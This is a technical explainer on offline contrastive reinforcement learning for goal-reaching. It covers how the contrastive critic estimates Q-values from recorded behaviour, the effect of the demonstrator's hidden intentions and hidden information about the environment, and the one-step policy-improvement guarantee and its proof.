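# Offline contrastive reinforcement learning as one step of policy improvement

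## Goal-reaching from recorded data, and what a policy-improvement step is

Offline contrastive reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings to train a machine to reach goals. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act in ways that collect reward. "Offline" means that the system learns only from existing data and never tries anything out during training. "Contrastive" means that one of the method's two neural networks learns by classifying futures as real or random.

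Suppose the recordings show a person walking around a building, or picking up blocks and putting them down. After training, a user names a goal, such as a certain room or arrangement of blocks, and the system has to reach it. A system that only copied the person would repeat their detours. But if the person sometimes took the short way, a system that could tell which recorded actions led quickly to which places could choose those actions instead. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrastive reinforcement learning and stated that, on a static dataset, it performs one step of approximate policy improvement over the behaviour in the data.

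### The setting

A state s is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of a robot arm and every block on the table. An action a is what the agent does at that moment. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives each action a probability in each state. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also takes the goal g as input, so one network can be used for every goal.

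*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a varied test bed for this problem, with 85 datasets. Each goal is a state, and the recordings carry no rewards or labels. The aim is to reach any state from any other in as few time steps as possible. Some of the datasets come from a competent but noisy controller that walks through a maze to one random destination after another. Others come from a controller that changes direction at random every ten time steps. In the block-handling data, a script repeatedly picks up a random block and sets it down somewhere else, but the test requires stacking, swapping or rearranging blocks.

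The demonstrator is the person or agent whose recorded actions make up the dataset, and may be skilled or quite aimless. The behaviour policy, β, is the rule or mixture of rules by which the demonstrator chose those actions. The learner usually does not know β. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) point out in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that β is hard to estimate because the data may come from people, from hand-designed controllers or from several policies at once.

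Offline learning is most appealing where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare and driving. But an offline learner that rates a bad action highly cannot discover the mistake by trying the action, as a learner that can experiment would soon do.

### The goal reward, and why the Q-value is a probability

A reward that arrives k time steps later has weight γ^k, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The state value V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π would take in s.

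Recordings of someone walking about contain no rewards, so goal-reaching needs one. For each goal g, Eysenbach and colleagues use the chance of landing on the goal at the very next time step:

r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a)

Nobody has to supply a measure of distance to the goal. Nor does the algorithm ever compute this reward; it exists for the sake of the analysis. Putting it into the definition of the Q-value gives

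Q^π(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥0} γ^k P(the agent is at g after k + 1 time steps | s, a, then π)

The reward k time steps from now is (1 − γ) times the probability that the state one step later is g, given the agent's state at time k. Averaging over the states the agent might be in at time k turns this conditional probability into the unconditional probability of being at g after k + 1 time steps.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^k are positive and add up to one, so they form a geometric probability distribution. The Q-value is therefore the probability that the agent is at g after a number of steps drawn at random from this distribution. The distribution of the agent's state at that random time is called the discounted state occupancy. In continuous spaces the Q-value is a probability density and can exceed one, but this does not affect the ranking of actions.

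The objective favours reaching the goal g soon and staying there. With γ = 0.99, the value in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, the average look-ahead is 100 time steps. An agent that reaches g after n time steps and stays there has a Q-value of γ^(n−1), which is 0.91 for n = 10 and 0.37 for n = 100. An agent that passes through g at the tenth time step and never returns has a Q-value of only 0.009.

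Because the value is now a frequency, we can estimate it from recordings by counting how often g occurred after someone took action a in state s, or by training a classifier on the same data, as the contrastive critic does. But the recordings show what happens when the demonstrator's policy β continues to act, so the estimate is of Q^β, the value of taking an action and then behaving like the demonstrator.

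### Policy iteration and the policy-improvement theorem

Policy iteration is the classical procedure for turning such values into better behaviour. It alternates between evaluation, which computes Q^π for the current policy π, and greedy improvement, which replaces π with a policy π′ that takes the action with the highest Q^π in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term "generalised policy iteration" for every method that alternates evaluation and improvement, including those that estimate the values from experience because they have no model of the environment.

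*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes the improvement as a check on whether a state's value would rise if the agent took a different first action and then followed its old policy. If so, the new policy takes that action whenever the agent is in that state. The check assumes a return to the old policy after one action, whereas the new policy never returns to it. The policy-improvement theorem shows that the new policy is still at least as good as the old one.

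Theorem. Suppose that in every state s the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions of π′ is at least V^π(s). Then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state.

Proof. Start in s, take one action from π′ and then go back to π. By assumption this is no worse than following π throughout:

V^π(s) ≤ E_π′[ r₀ + γ V^π(s₁) ]

The same assumption holds in s₁, so V^π(s₁) is in turn no larger than the value of taking one more action from π′ there. Substituting gives

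V^π(s) ≤ E_π′[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² V^π(s₂) ]

After n substitutions the right-hand side consists of n rewards collected under π′ plus a remainder, γ^n times the expected value of V^π(s_n). With bounded values the remainder shrinks to nothing as n grows, and what is left is V^π′(s). ∎

The greedy policy always meets the condition, because the largest Q-value in a state is at least as large as the average. Poupart (2025), in *CS885 Lecture 2b*, proves the same monotonic improvement in matrix form and adds that, with finitely many states and actions, policy iteration reaches the optimal policy after finitely many steps. This is because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and each step produces a strictly better one until none exists.

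Poupart's worked example has four states, two actions and a discount of 0.9. The starting policy takes the first action everywhere, and its values are 0, 0, 10 and 10. One greedy step switches the action in three of the four states, and the values rise to 31.6, 38.6, 44.0 and 54.2. A second step changes nothing, so the policy is already optimal after the first. The first state's value rises from 0 to 31.6 even though its action stays the same, because the agent now acts better in the states that follow.

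In goal-reaching, each goal g has its own reward and therefore defines its own decision problem, so the theorem applies to one goal at a time, with g held fixed. It requires exact Q-values that all belong to the same policy π. Both requirements are hard to meet with recorded data. Estimated Q-values contain errors, which can make the new policy somewhat worse than the old one, and a dataset often mixes behaviour aimed at many different goals.

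A single policy-improvement step can also be used on its own. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) describes a method that simulates many trajectories from the current state for each candidate action, following a fixed base policy after that action. It then averages the rewards and takes the action with the highest average. An offline learner tries to estimate the same averages but cannot run the simulations. In a large state space, the recorded data may contain only one action for any exact state, so the learner has to compare actions using a network that generalises across similar states.

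### A step is not a gradient update

Neural networks learn through gradient updates, small changes to their weights that each use one batch of data. A policy-improvement step replaces one policy with another and can take any number of gradient updates. Prudencio and colleagues call a single update an iteration and reserve "step" for the many iterations needed for the relevant quantity to converge.

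Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared three schemes that differed in how often they re-estimated the policy's Q-values as it changed. They first trained a network to estimate Q^β, using two million gradient updates, and then gave each scheme 100,000 updates to the policy network.

| Scheme | Policy updates before each re-estimate | Q-network updates per re-estimate | Improvement steps |
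|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | no re-estimate | none | 1 |
| Multi-step | 20,000 | 200,000 | 5 |
| Iterative actor-critic | 1 | 2 | 100,000 very partial ones |

A method's row in the table depends on the number of different policies whose Q-values it is used to estimate. On a fixed dataset, contrastive reinforcement learning belongs in the first row, even though its training loop alternates between critic and actor updates as in the last row. The critic's training examples are futures from the recordings, which stay the same however much the actor changes. Park and colleagues accordingly classify contrastive reinforcement learning as a "one-step" algorithm.

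### Monte Carlo estimates, temporal-difference learning and stitching

There are two common ways to estimate Q-values from a recorded trajectory, and Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, set their update rules side by side:

Monte Carlo: Q(s_t, a_t) ← G_t

Temporal difference (TD): Q(s_t, a_t) ← r_t + γ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

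Here G_t is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. A Monte Carlo estimate uses the whole recorded future. TD learning uses one time step and its own current estimate of the rest, which is called bootstrapping. According to *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), bootstrapping can make the estimates diverge when a neural network represents them. Monte Carlo estimation avoids that problem but is often much less efficient.

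TD learning can support one step of policy improvement or many, depending on where a_{t+1} comes from. If a_{t+1} is the recorded action, TD learning estimates Q^β, as Monte Carlo estimation does, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues built their one-step method this way. If a_{t+1} comes from a new policy, TD learning estimates that policy's values, which makes a second improvement step possible. Monte Carlo estimation doesn't offer this choice, because the recorded futures come from β. One could reweight whole trajectories by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them, but the weight is a product over every time step and becomes unmanageable on long trajectories.

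Bootstrapping also makes stitching possible, at least in principle, which means reaching a goal by joining parts of trajectories when no single trajectory covers the whole route. Suppose one recording goes from A to W and stops there, and another goes from W to G in a single time step and stays. No recording that starts at A contains G, so the Monte Carlo estimate for reaching G from A is zero. TD learning first gives the move from W to G a value of 1, and then gives the last move into W a value of γ, because the move to G can follow it. The Monte Carlo estimate is zero partly because the first recording stopped at W. If the demonstrator had kept walking, they might well have reached G.

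In this example the trajectories share a waypoint, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues call exact stitching. In generalised stitching, the first trajectory ends at one place and the second begins at another, so the learner has to connect them by treating similar states alike. They expect generalised stitching to be the normal case outside small, simple worlds, and compare an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which hardly ever does. Stitching is useful even when every recording is flawless. For example, some OGBench maze datasets contain only trips of at most four maze cells, and the test routes can require joining as many as eight of these trips.

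### Why the number of steps matters

With zero improvement steps, the system copies the demonstrator. With one, it picks the actions that worked out best given how the demonstrator behaved afterward, and the recordings provide direct evidence of this. A second step needs the Q-values of the improved policy, but the recordings include that policy's choices only where the demonstrator made the same ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that as a policy moves further from the demonstrator's policy β, there are effectively fewer recorded examples for estimating its value, so the estimate gets noisier.

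The number of steps roughly describes how far optimisation has moved away from demonstrated behaviour, but it is not a measure of distance. A single greedy step can change the action in every state, and in Poupart's example one step was enough to reach the optimum. The number of steps does determine which policy the values assume will choose future actions.

Suppose a building has a shortcut through a door. The demonstrator often walks up to the door but has gone through it only a few times. One improvement step is enough for an agent standing at the door to learn to go through. An agent at the entrance may still take the long way round, because under β, walking up to the door was usually followed by turning back. Only a second step, which evaluates a policy that does go through the door, gives full credit to walking towards it.

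## What a contrastive critic trained on recorded behaviour estimates

The contrastive critic uses a score, f(s, a, g), to distinguish real futures from random ones. The score should be high when state g is much more likely to follow state s and action a than to be drawn at random.

### One training step

Eysenbach and colleagues train the critic on batches of recorded examples, with 1,024 examples per batch in their offline experiments. Each training step goes as follows.

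1. Draw 1,024 state-action pairs (s, a) at random from the recordings.
2. For each pair, draw a look-ahead time from the geometric distribution with discount γ, and take the state that the same trajectory reached after that many time steps. This state is the pair's positive example.
3. Feed each pair to one network, which outputs a vector φ(s, a), and each future state to another, which outputs a vector ψ(g). Both vectors have 16 entries.
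4. Score every pair against every future state with the inner product f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g). The result is a table of 1,024 × 1,024 scores.
5. Change the weights of both networks so that the scores on the diagonal, where a pair meets its own future, rise and all the others fall.

Each score off the diagonal is for a state-action pair and a future state from another example, nearly always from another trajectory. These mismatches are the negative examples, and a batch contains about a million of them. They take little computation because the networks process only 1,024 state-action pairs and 1,024 future states.

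Written as a formula, training maximises

E[ log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))) ]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The positive g⁺ comes from p(g | s, a), the discounted state occupancy after s and a in the recordings. The negative g⁻ comes from p(g), which is the same distribution averaged over all the recorded pairs.

The formula does not account for recordings ending. With γ = 0.99, 37% of the look-ahead times exceed 100 time steps. A trajectory with only 100 steps left has no states that far ahead, so its positives come from a nearer future than the theory assumes.

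### What the best possible critic computes

Take one triple (s, a, g), and suppose that the critic can give every triple whatever score is best for it. The triple turns up as a positive with frequency p(s, a) p(g | s, a) and as a negative with frequency p(s, a) p(g). Its contribution to the objective is therefore

p(s, a) [ p(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f)) ]

This is a concave function of f, so its maximum lies where the derivative is zero:

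p(g | s, a) (1 − σ(f)) − p(g) σ(f) = 0

Rearranging gives σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) = p(g | s, a)/p(g). The left-hand side is e^f, and so the optimal score is

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

For the goal-reaching reward, p(g | s, a) is the Q-value, which gives Lemma 4.1 of Eysenbach and colleagues:

exp f*(s, a, g) = Q(s, a, g) / p(g)

The critic thus estimates a Q-value divided by how common the goal is in the data. The division does no harm because, for a given goal, it divides every action's Q-value by the same number and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose the study makes up 1% of all future states in a set of recordings and the kitchen 20%, and a person in the hall can turn left or right. The Q-values of both turns are divided by 0.01 if the goal is the study and by 0.2 if it is the kitchen, so the better turn for each goal still scores higher.

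| Goal | Probability after left | Probability after right | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 3% | 0.5% | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Kitchen | 10% | 30% | −0.69 | 0.41 |

To reach the study, an agent compares the two scores in the first row. Both contain the same p(g), so they rank the actions as the probabilities do. Scores for different goals are not comparable. For example, turning left scores higher for the study than turning right does for the kitchen, although turning right is ten times as likely to lead to the kitchen as turning left is to lead to the study.

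The published code gives every entry in the table of scores equal weight, so there are 1,023 negatives for each positive. This lowers every optimal score by log 1,023, or about 6.9, but doesn't change the ranking of actions because the shift is the same for all of them.

One could also train a network to output the probability p(g | s, a) itself, but its outputs would have to sum to one over all possible states, which is hard to ensure when states are complicated. Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm that pushes an object, varying the number of goal coordinates from one to seven. The contrastive critic did better once the goal had four or more.

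The derivation assumed that each triple could have its own best score. A real critic has to compute all its scores from vectors with 16 entries, which may not be enough to represent f* exactly. More seriously, the loss determines f* only for state-action pairs that occur in the data. If nobody in the recordings opened a window, no training example includes that action, and the network's score for it is extrapolation.

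### InfoNCE and the factor that can reorder actions

A popular alternative to the binary loss is InfoNCE, which makes the critic pick the true future out of a line-up. For one pair (s, a), the critic scores B candidate states, of which g₁ is the true future and the rest are random. Training maximises the logarithm of

exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ_j exp f(s, a, g_j)

Adding the same number to all B scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. InfoNCE therefore leaves one number undetermined for every state-action pair, and its optimum is

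f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / (p(g) c(s, a)) ]

where c(s, a) can be any positive function. Unlike p(g), it can differ between actions. In the example above, the ratios p(g | s, a)/p(g) for the study are 3 for left and 0.5 for right. If c happens to be 10 for left and 1 for right, the critic's values become 0.3 and 0.5, and the wrong turn looks better. The loss is just as low as before.

Eysenbach and colleagues remove this freedom with a penalty on the logarithm of the summed exponentials, computed over random states g_j:

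[ log Σ_j exp f(s, a, g_j) ]²

At an InfoNCE optimum, each term in the sum is the ratio p(g_j | s, a)/p(g_j) divided by c(s, a). When g_j comes from p(g), the ratio averages exactly one, because its average is the sum of p(g | s, a) over all states g. The whole sum is therefore close to B/c(s, a), and the penalty is smallest when c(s, a) = B for every state-action pair. Eysenbach and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.01. Their derivation replaces the sum with an average, which gives c = 1 instead. Either constant is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect how they are ranked.

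In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) give the penalty a weight of 0.1 and call it essential because InfoNCE performs much worse without it. They also compared ten contrastive losses on agents that collect their own data, and found the InfoNCE family among the most effective and the binary loss among the least. This suggests that how well a network trains with a loss matters more than whether the loss has a clean optimum in theory.

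By default, Bortkiewicz and colleagues use a symmetric loss, which adds a second task in which the goal is fixed and the critic has to pick the state-action pair that led to it from several candidates. This reverse loss also leaves a term undetermined, but that term depends only on the goal, so it doesn't affect how an agent compares actions. If both losses reach their optimum, the undetermined term must be the same constant for every action and goal. In theory the symmetric loss therefore doesn't need the penalty, although they add it to every loss they test.

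*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both directions to pretrain a robot model on 167 billion tokens of data. Its goals are written instructions instead of states. An instruction has no position in time, so the reverse loss weights each state-action pair by γ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of time steps left until the demonstration ends. The paper proves that the best score is then log Q(s, a, l) + C(l) for an instruction l, where Q is the Q-function of the expert who gave the demonstrations. The robot still learns its actions by imitation, and the contrastive losses are used to improve the network's internal representations.

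### Whose Q-value it is

The critic estimates the value of an action assuming that the policy that collected the data, rather than the new actor, chooses the actions that follow. This is why Eysenbach and colleagues call the method on-policy.

That policy usually had aims of its own. The commanded goal is the goal that the data-collecting policy was pursuing, and it may differ from the state that the trajectory reached. The critic does not receive the commanded goal as an input. It pools the data from all commanded goals, so Lemma 4.1 concerns the average policy

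β(a | s) = Σ_h β(a | s, h) p(h | s)

where h is the commanded goal and p(h | s) is the share of visits to s on which the demonstrator was pursuing it. An agent that wants to reach g would be better served by the Q-values of a policy that pursues g, and these can rank the actions differently.

Suppose a house's study is five steps from the hall by the east door and twenty by the west door. The east door also leads to the kitchen, and nine in ten people who use it want the kitchen. The west door leads only to the study, and everyone stays where they arrive. With γ = 0.99, the Q-values for someone who wants to reach the study are γ⁴ = 0.96 for going east and γ¹⁹ = 0.83 for going west. In the pooled recordings, only one in ten people who go east end up in the study, so the value of going east falls to 0.096 while the value of going west stays at 0.83, and the critic ranks the longer route first.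 Eysenbach and colleagues prove their improvement guarantee only for a version that filters the training examples to keep this kind of discrepancy small.

The critic estimates the futures in the pooled data, which can differ from those the average policy would produce. Eysenbach and colleagues treat the two as equal. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that they match in the overall share of time spent in each state, but can differ in the futures that follow a particular state. This is because a real demonstrator keeps pursuing the same goal, whereas the average policy chooses afresh in every state.

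The counterexample has five states and two data-collecting policies. One goes from state 2 to state 3 but never on to state 4. The other goes from state 3 to state 4 but never visits state 2. The average policy mixes their choices in state 3, so it sometimes travels from state 2 to state 4. No recorded trajectory does this, however many there are, so a contrastive critic trained on this data would treat state 4 as unreachable from state 2.

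Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, describe what training on recorded futures gives instead, which is a mixture of the separate policies' occupancies:

p(g | s, a) = Σ_h p(h | s, a) p_h(g | s, a)

Here p_h is the occupancy under the policy with aim h. The mixture equals the Q-value of the average policy in special cases, such as when a single policy with no hidden aims produced all the data.

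### Hidden intentions

The weights p(h | s, a) in this mixture depend on the action, because an action is evidence about the demonstrator who took it. An action can therefore score highly merely because it reveals where the demonstrator was already going.

Suppose everyone now leaves the hall by the east door. One visitor in ten wants the study, and only these visitors whistle before they set off. Whistling doesn't move them, but every visitor who whistles reaches the study six steps later, so whistling gets a value of γ⁵ = 0.95, against 0.096 for going east. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action therefore stays in the hall and keeps whistling forever.

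Under the average policy, whistling has a value of only about 0.1, because nine in ten visitors to the hall go on to the kitchen. The policy-improvement theorem does not guarantee improvement here, since the critic's values are not all values of a single policy that acts on the current state.

Commanded goals are only one source of the problem. Ghugare and colleagues let h stand for anything that influenced the demonstrator but is missing from the data, such as a spoken instruction or the user's identity. Recording h as part of the state would solve the problem. Estimates built from single time steps, as in TD learning, also avoid the whistling error, because where a whistle leaves the visitor one step later doesn't depend on the visitor's plans.

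### Hidden information about the environment

The problem is worse when the demonstrator knows something that affects what the environment does next, because then even single recorded time steps are misleading. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem and proposes a method called Causal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning.

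Their simplest example is a grid world with two routes to a goal. The short route takes about 13 steps and runs beside lava, while the safe route takes about 39. A south wind blows in one time step out of ten, and an agent that steps forward from any of six exposed cells while it is blowing lands in the lava. The demonstrator can feel the wind and waits for it to pass, but the learner has no record of it. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 952 took the short route, and every one reached the goal.

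A contrastive critic scores stepping forward beside the lava as perfectly safe, but an agent that cannot observe the wind has only about a 0.9⁶ = 0.53 probability of surviving six exposed cells. In all five training runs, standard contrastive reinforcement learning took the short route and succeeded in 51.3% of test episodes.

Huang and colleagues formalise this with a hidden variable u, drawn afresh at each time step, that influences both the demonstrator's action and the next state. The recordings provide P(s′ | s, a), the distribution of next states when the demonstrator chose a. An agent needs P_a(s′ | s), the distribution when somebody takes action a regardless of u. To connect the two, they define T(s, a, a′, s′) as the probability that action a would have led to s′ on an occasion when the demonstrator actually chose a′. Averaging over the demonstrator's choices gives

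P_a(s′ | s) = Σ_{a′} P(a′ | s) T(s, a, a′, s′)

The data determine only the term with a′ = a, because the demonstrator took action a. The worst-case construction fills in the other terms with the outcomes that make reaching the goal least likely. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting value is never higher than the true Q-value.

At an exposed cell, the demonstrator steps forward nine times out of ten and waits once. The worst case for stepping forward is therefore the recorded outcome with probability 0.9 and the lava with probability 0.1. This is correct, because the demonstrator waits exactly when the wind would be fatal.

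The bound is far too pessimistic for rare actions. Only 48 of the 1,000 demonstrations took the safe route, so the exact worst-case bound at the fork gives that route a 95% chance of disaster. An agent guided by this bound would still take the short route.

Huang and colleagues get around this with further assumptions. In the grid world, they model turning as fully predictable and keep the outcomes of unrecorded forward moves close to recorded ones. For continuous actions, they assume that the outcome changes only gradually with the agent's action and with the demonstrator's. They then train a neural network to fit T to the recorded transitions where a′ = a. Elsewhere, training pushes the network's predictions towards states that unskilled behaviour reached, such as the lava.

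The critic's positive examples now come from futures simulated with this network, in which the current actor chooses the actions. The critic therefore now estimates the current actor's Q-value in a pessimistic model of the environment. Simulating new futures as the actor changes allows repeated policy improvement within that model, so Causal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning is no longer a one-step method.

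Huang and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, each with a risky short route and a safe long one. They compared it with standard contrastive reinforcement learning and three other methods. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) imitates recorded actions after labelling each with a state that the trajectory later reached. GCIQL and HIQL use TD learning to learn values from single recorded time steps. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

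| Task | Causal contrastive | Standard contrastive | GCBC | GCIQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.586 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Point in a maze with swamps | 1.000 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.176 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze with falling rocks | 0.815 | 0.629 | 0.498 | 0.616 | 0.409 |

In the swamp maze, the short route crosses three cells, each with a 0.3 probability of trapping the agent. An agent that always takes this route should succeed with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and standard contrastive reinforcement learning succeeded at almost exactly this rate. It never took the detour, even though 1,451 of the 6,600 recorded episodes ended in a swamp.

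The first two tasks are good evidence that hidden information was the cause. GCIQL and HIQL can improve on the demonstrator repeatedly, yet they did no better than standard contrastive reinforcement learning, so repeated improvement alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Pessimism about unrecorded outcomes is the likelier reason. However, the new method had extra data in the corridor, where its model learned what failure looks like from 1,000 random trajectories that the other methods didn't use.

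The robot task is weaker evidence. The theory assumes that the hidden variable changes independently at every time step, but the timing of the rockfalls is fixed at the start of each episode. The simulated futures last 90 steps, while the discount of 0.999 implies an average look-ahead of 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also gave their transition model 300 additional episodes in which they had forced the demonstrator to cross when it would have waited, keeping only those that ended in a collision. The other methods' training data contained no collisions, so the gain of 0.186 over standard contrastive reinforcement learning may come as much from this extra data as from the worst-case reasoning.

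## The actor's update and the one-step guarantee

The critic scores actions, and the actor, the network that represents the goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), chooses them. In each actor update, the learner takes a batch of recorded states, pairs each state with a goal, samples an action from the actor for each pair, and computes the critic's score for that action. It then changes the actor's weights in the direction that raises the score, keeping the critic's weights fixed.

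### The greedy optimum

Eysenbach and colleagues train the actor to maximise

E[ f(s, a, g) ]

where s and g are a random state and a random goal from the data, and a comes from π(a | s, g). With an optimal critic, this is the same as maximising the average of log Q(s, a, g), because the critic's other term, log p(g), does not depend on the action.

In the tabular case, there are finitely many states and actions, and the learner can store a separate entry for each combination. For one state and one goal, the objective is then Σ_a π(a | s, g) f(s, a, g). This is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score. The best actor therefore puts all its probability on the action with the highest score, which also has the highest Q-value.

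In the earlier example of the hall, turning left scored 1.10 for the study and turning right scored −0.69. An actor that turns left with probability q gets 1.79q − 0.69 on average, which is largest at q = 1. This average doesn't depend on how often the demonstrator turned left, so the actor would turn left every time even if the demonstrator had done so on one visit in a thousand, and even if the two scores were almost equal. A small error in the critic can therefore completely reverse the actor's choice, which is one reason the offline version penalizes departures from the recorded actions.

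A real actor uses the same weights for every state, so improving one choice can worsen another. The logarithm of Q in the objective then affects which compromise is best. Suppose the actor has to behave the same way in two equally common states and has two options. The first gives a probability of reaching the goal of 0.9 from one state and 0.01 from the other, while the second gives 0.3 from both. The first option has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.3, but its average logarithm is lower, −2.36 against −1.20, so the second option scores higher on the objective.

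The mix of training goals doesn't affect the tabular optimum, as long as every goal appears sometimes, but it has a large effect in practice. Eysenbach and colleagues compared ways of choosing these goals for agents that collect their own data. Random goals worked best. States reached later in the same trajectory worked consistently badly, perhaps because they are mostly easy goals, and a mixture of the two fell in between. The offline experiments nevertheless used later states from the same trajectory.

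For tasks with camera images, the actor's objective also includes a bonus for randomness in its choices. With a bonus of α times the entropy of the action distribution, the tabular optimum gives each action a probability proportional to Q^(1/α), so better actions are more likely but none is certain. The guarantee below applies to the greedy actor, without the bonus.

### What the lemma assumes and promises

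Many datasets come from a collector that pursued one goal at a time. We write β_g for the collector's behaviour when its commanded goal is g. When asked to reach g, the new actor should ideally do at least as well as β_g. But the critic pools trajectories from all commands, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that relabelling a trajectory with a new goal makes it off-policy, meaning that it comes from a policy other than the one of interest.

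Eysenbach and colleagues deal with this by adding a filter. Suppose that the collector was pursuing h, and take the segment of its trajectory that runs from a state-action pair (s, a) to a later state g. The learner discards the training example (s, a, g) if

| P(segment | β_h) / P(segment | β_g) − 1 | > ε

The numerator is the probability that the collector produces this segment under the command it actually had, and the denominator is the probability that it produces the same segment under a command to go where the segment ended. The environment's probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves a product of ratios β_h(a | s)/β_g(a | s), one for each time step.

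For example, suppose a collector heading for the kitchen ends up in the study, by a route that it takes 2% of the time when its goal is the kitchen and 50% of the time when its goal is the study. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.04, which differs from one by 0.96, so the filter discards this example unless ε is at least 0.96.

The filter comes from *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, in which Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) analysed imitation of trajectories relabelled with the outcomes they reached. One could instead keep every example and weight it by a ratio of this kind, but they note that such weights typically have high variance. A smaller ε leaves less training data but reduces the error from sharing data between goals, and a larger ε does the opposite.

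Lemma 4.2 of Eysenbach and colleagues makes these assumptions:

- States and actions are tabular.
- The critic is Bayes-optimal, which means that it has reached the optimal score f* for the training distribution.
- π′ is the goal-conditioned policy after one iteration of contrastive reinforcement learning with filtering parameter ε.

Then, for every goal g that the collector has a positive probability of being told to pursue,

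E_π′[ Σ_t γ^t r_g(s_t, a_t) ] ≥ E_β_g[ Σ_t γ^t r_g(s_t, a_t) ] − 2γε/(1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the new actor's return (its expected discounted sum of rewards) when it pursues g. The right-hand side is the collector's return for the same goal, minus an allowance for error.

### The proof

The published proof combines two existing results. One bounds the difference between the pooled Q-values and those of β_g, and the other bounds the harm from acting greedily on slightly wrong Q-values.

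Fix a goal g and use its reward throughout. Let R(τ) be the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory τ, which lies between 0 and 1. Let P_g(τ) and P_h(τ) be the probabilities of τ when the collector starts with action a in state s and then follows β_g or β_h, and let Q_g(s, a) and Q_h(s, a) be the corresponding Q-values. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues bound the gap between them as follows:

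|Q_g(s, a) − Q_h(s, a)| = | Σ_τ (P_g(τ) − P_h(τ)) R(τ) | ≤ Σ_τ P_g(τ) | 1 − P_h(τ)/P_g(τ) | ≤ ε

The first inequality uses the fact that R(τ) is at most 1. They attribute the last one to the filter.

The gap is slightly smaller, at most γε. The reward for the first time step depends only on s and a, so it is the same under both commands. Only the later rewards can differ, and they all carry an extra factor of γ.

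The critic's value is the average

Q̂(s, a) = Σ_h p(h | s, a) Q_h(s, a)

Every term lies within γε of Q_g(s, a), so the average does too. Bounding this mixture directly, instead of the Q-value of the average policy, avoids the problem behind the whistling example.

Now let a* be the action with the highest Q̂ in state s, and let V_g(s) be the state value under β_g. Then

Q_g(s, a*) ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − γε ≥ Σ_a β_g(a | s) Q̂(s, a) − γε ≥ V_g(s) − 2γε

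The middle inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as any average. The factor of two appears because the critic's estimates may be too high by γε for the chosen action and too low by γε for the collector's usual actions.

Taking a* once and then going back to β_g therefore costs at most 2γε. The new actor never goes back, so it may lose this much at every time step. Repeating the substitution from the proof of the policy-improvement theorem adds up these losses, with a weight of γ^t for the loss t steps ahead:

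2γε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ) ∎

RL Theory's *Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), a set of lecture notes, gives the general form of this second half. If a policy is greedy with respect to Q-values that are wrong by at most ε, each decision loses at most 2ε, and the discounted sum of these losses over all decisions is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The bound holds whatever the source of the errors, so the argument can treat the mixing of commanded goals like any other error in the values.

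Lemma 4.2 does not account for errors in the critic. Huang and colleagues prove a version that does, for the critic they train on simulated futures. Those futures involve no conflicting commands, so no filter is needed. If the critic's Q-values are wrong by at most δ, the new policy's Q-value for every state and action is at least the old one minus 2γδ/(1 − γ). Including both kinds of error in the proof above gives a maximum loss in return of 2(γε + δ)/(1 − γ).

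### How small the errors have to be

The lemma bounds how much worse the new policy can be than the old one, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. Even when ε = 0, the new policy may be no better, because the collector may already have been optimal. When ε is positive, the new policy may be worse.

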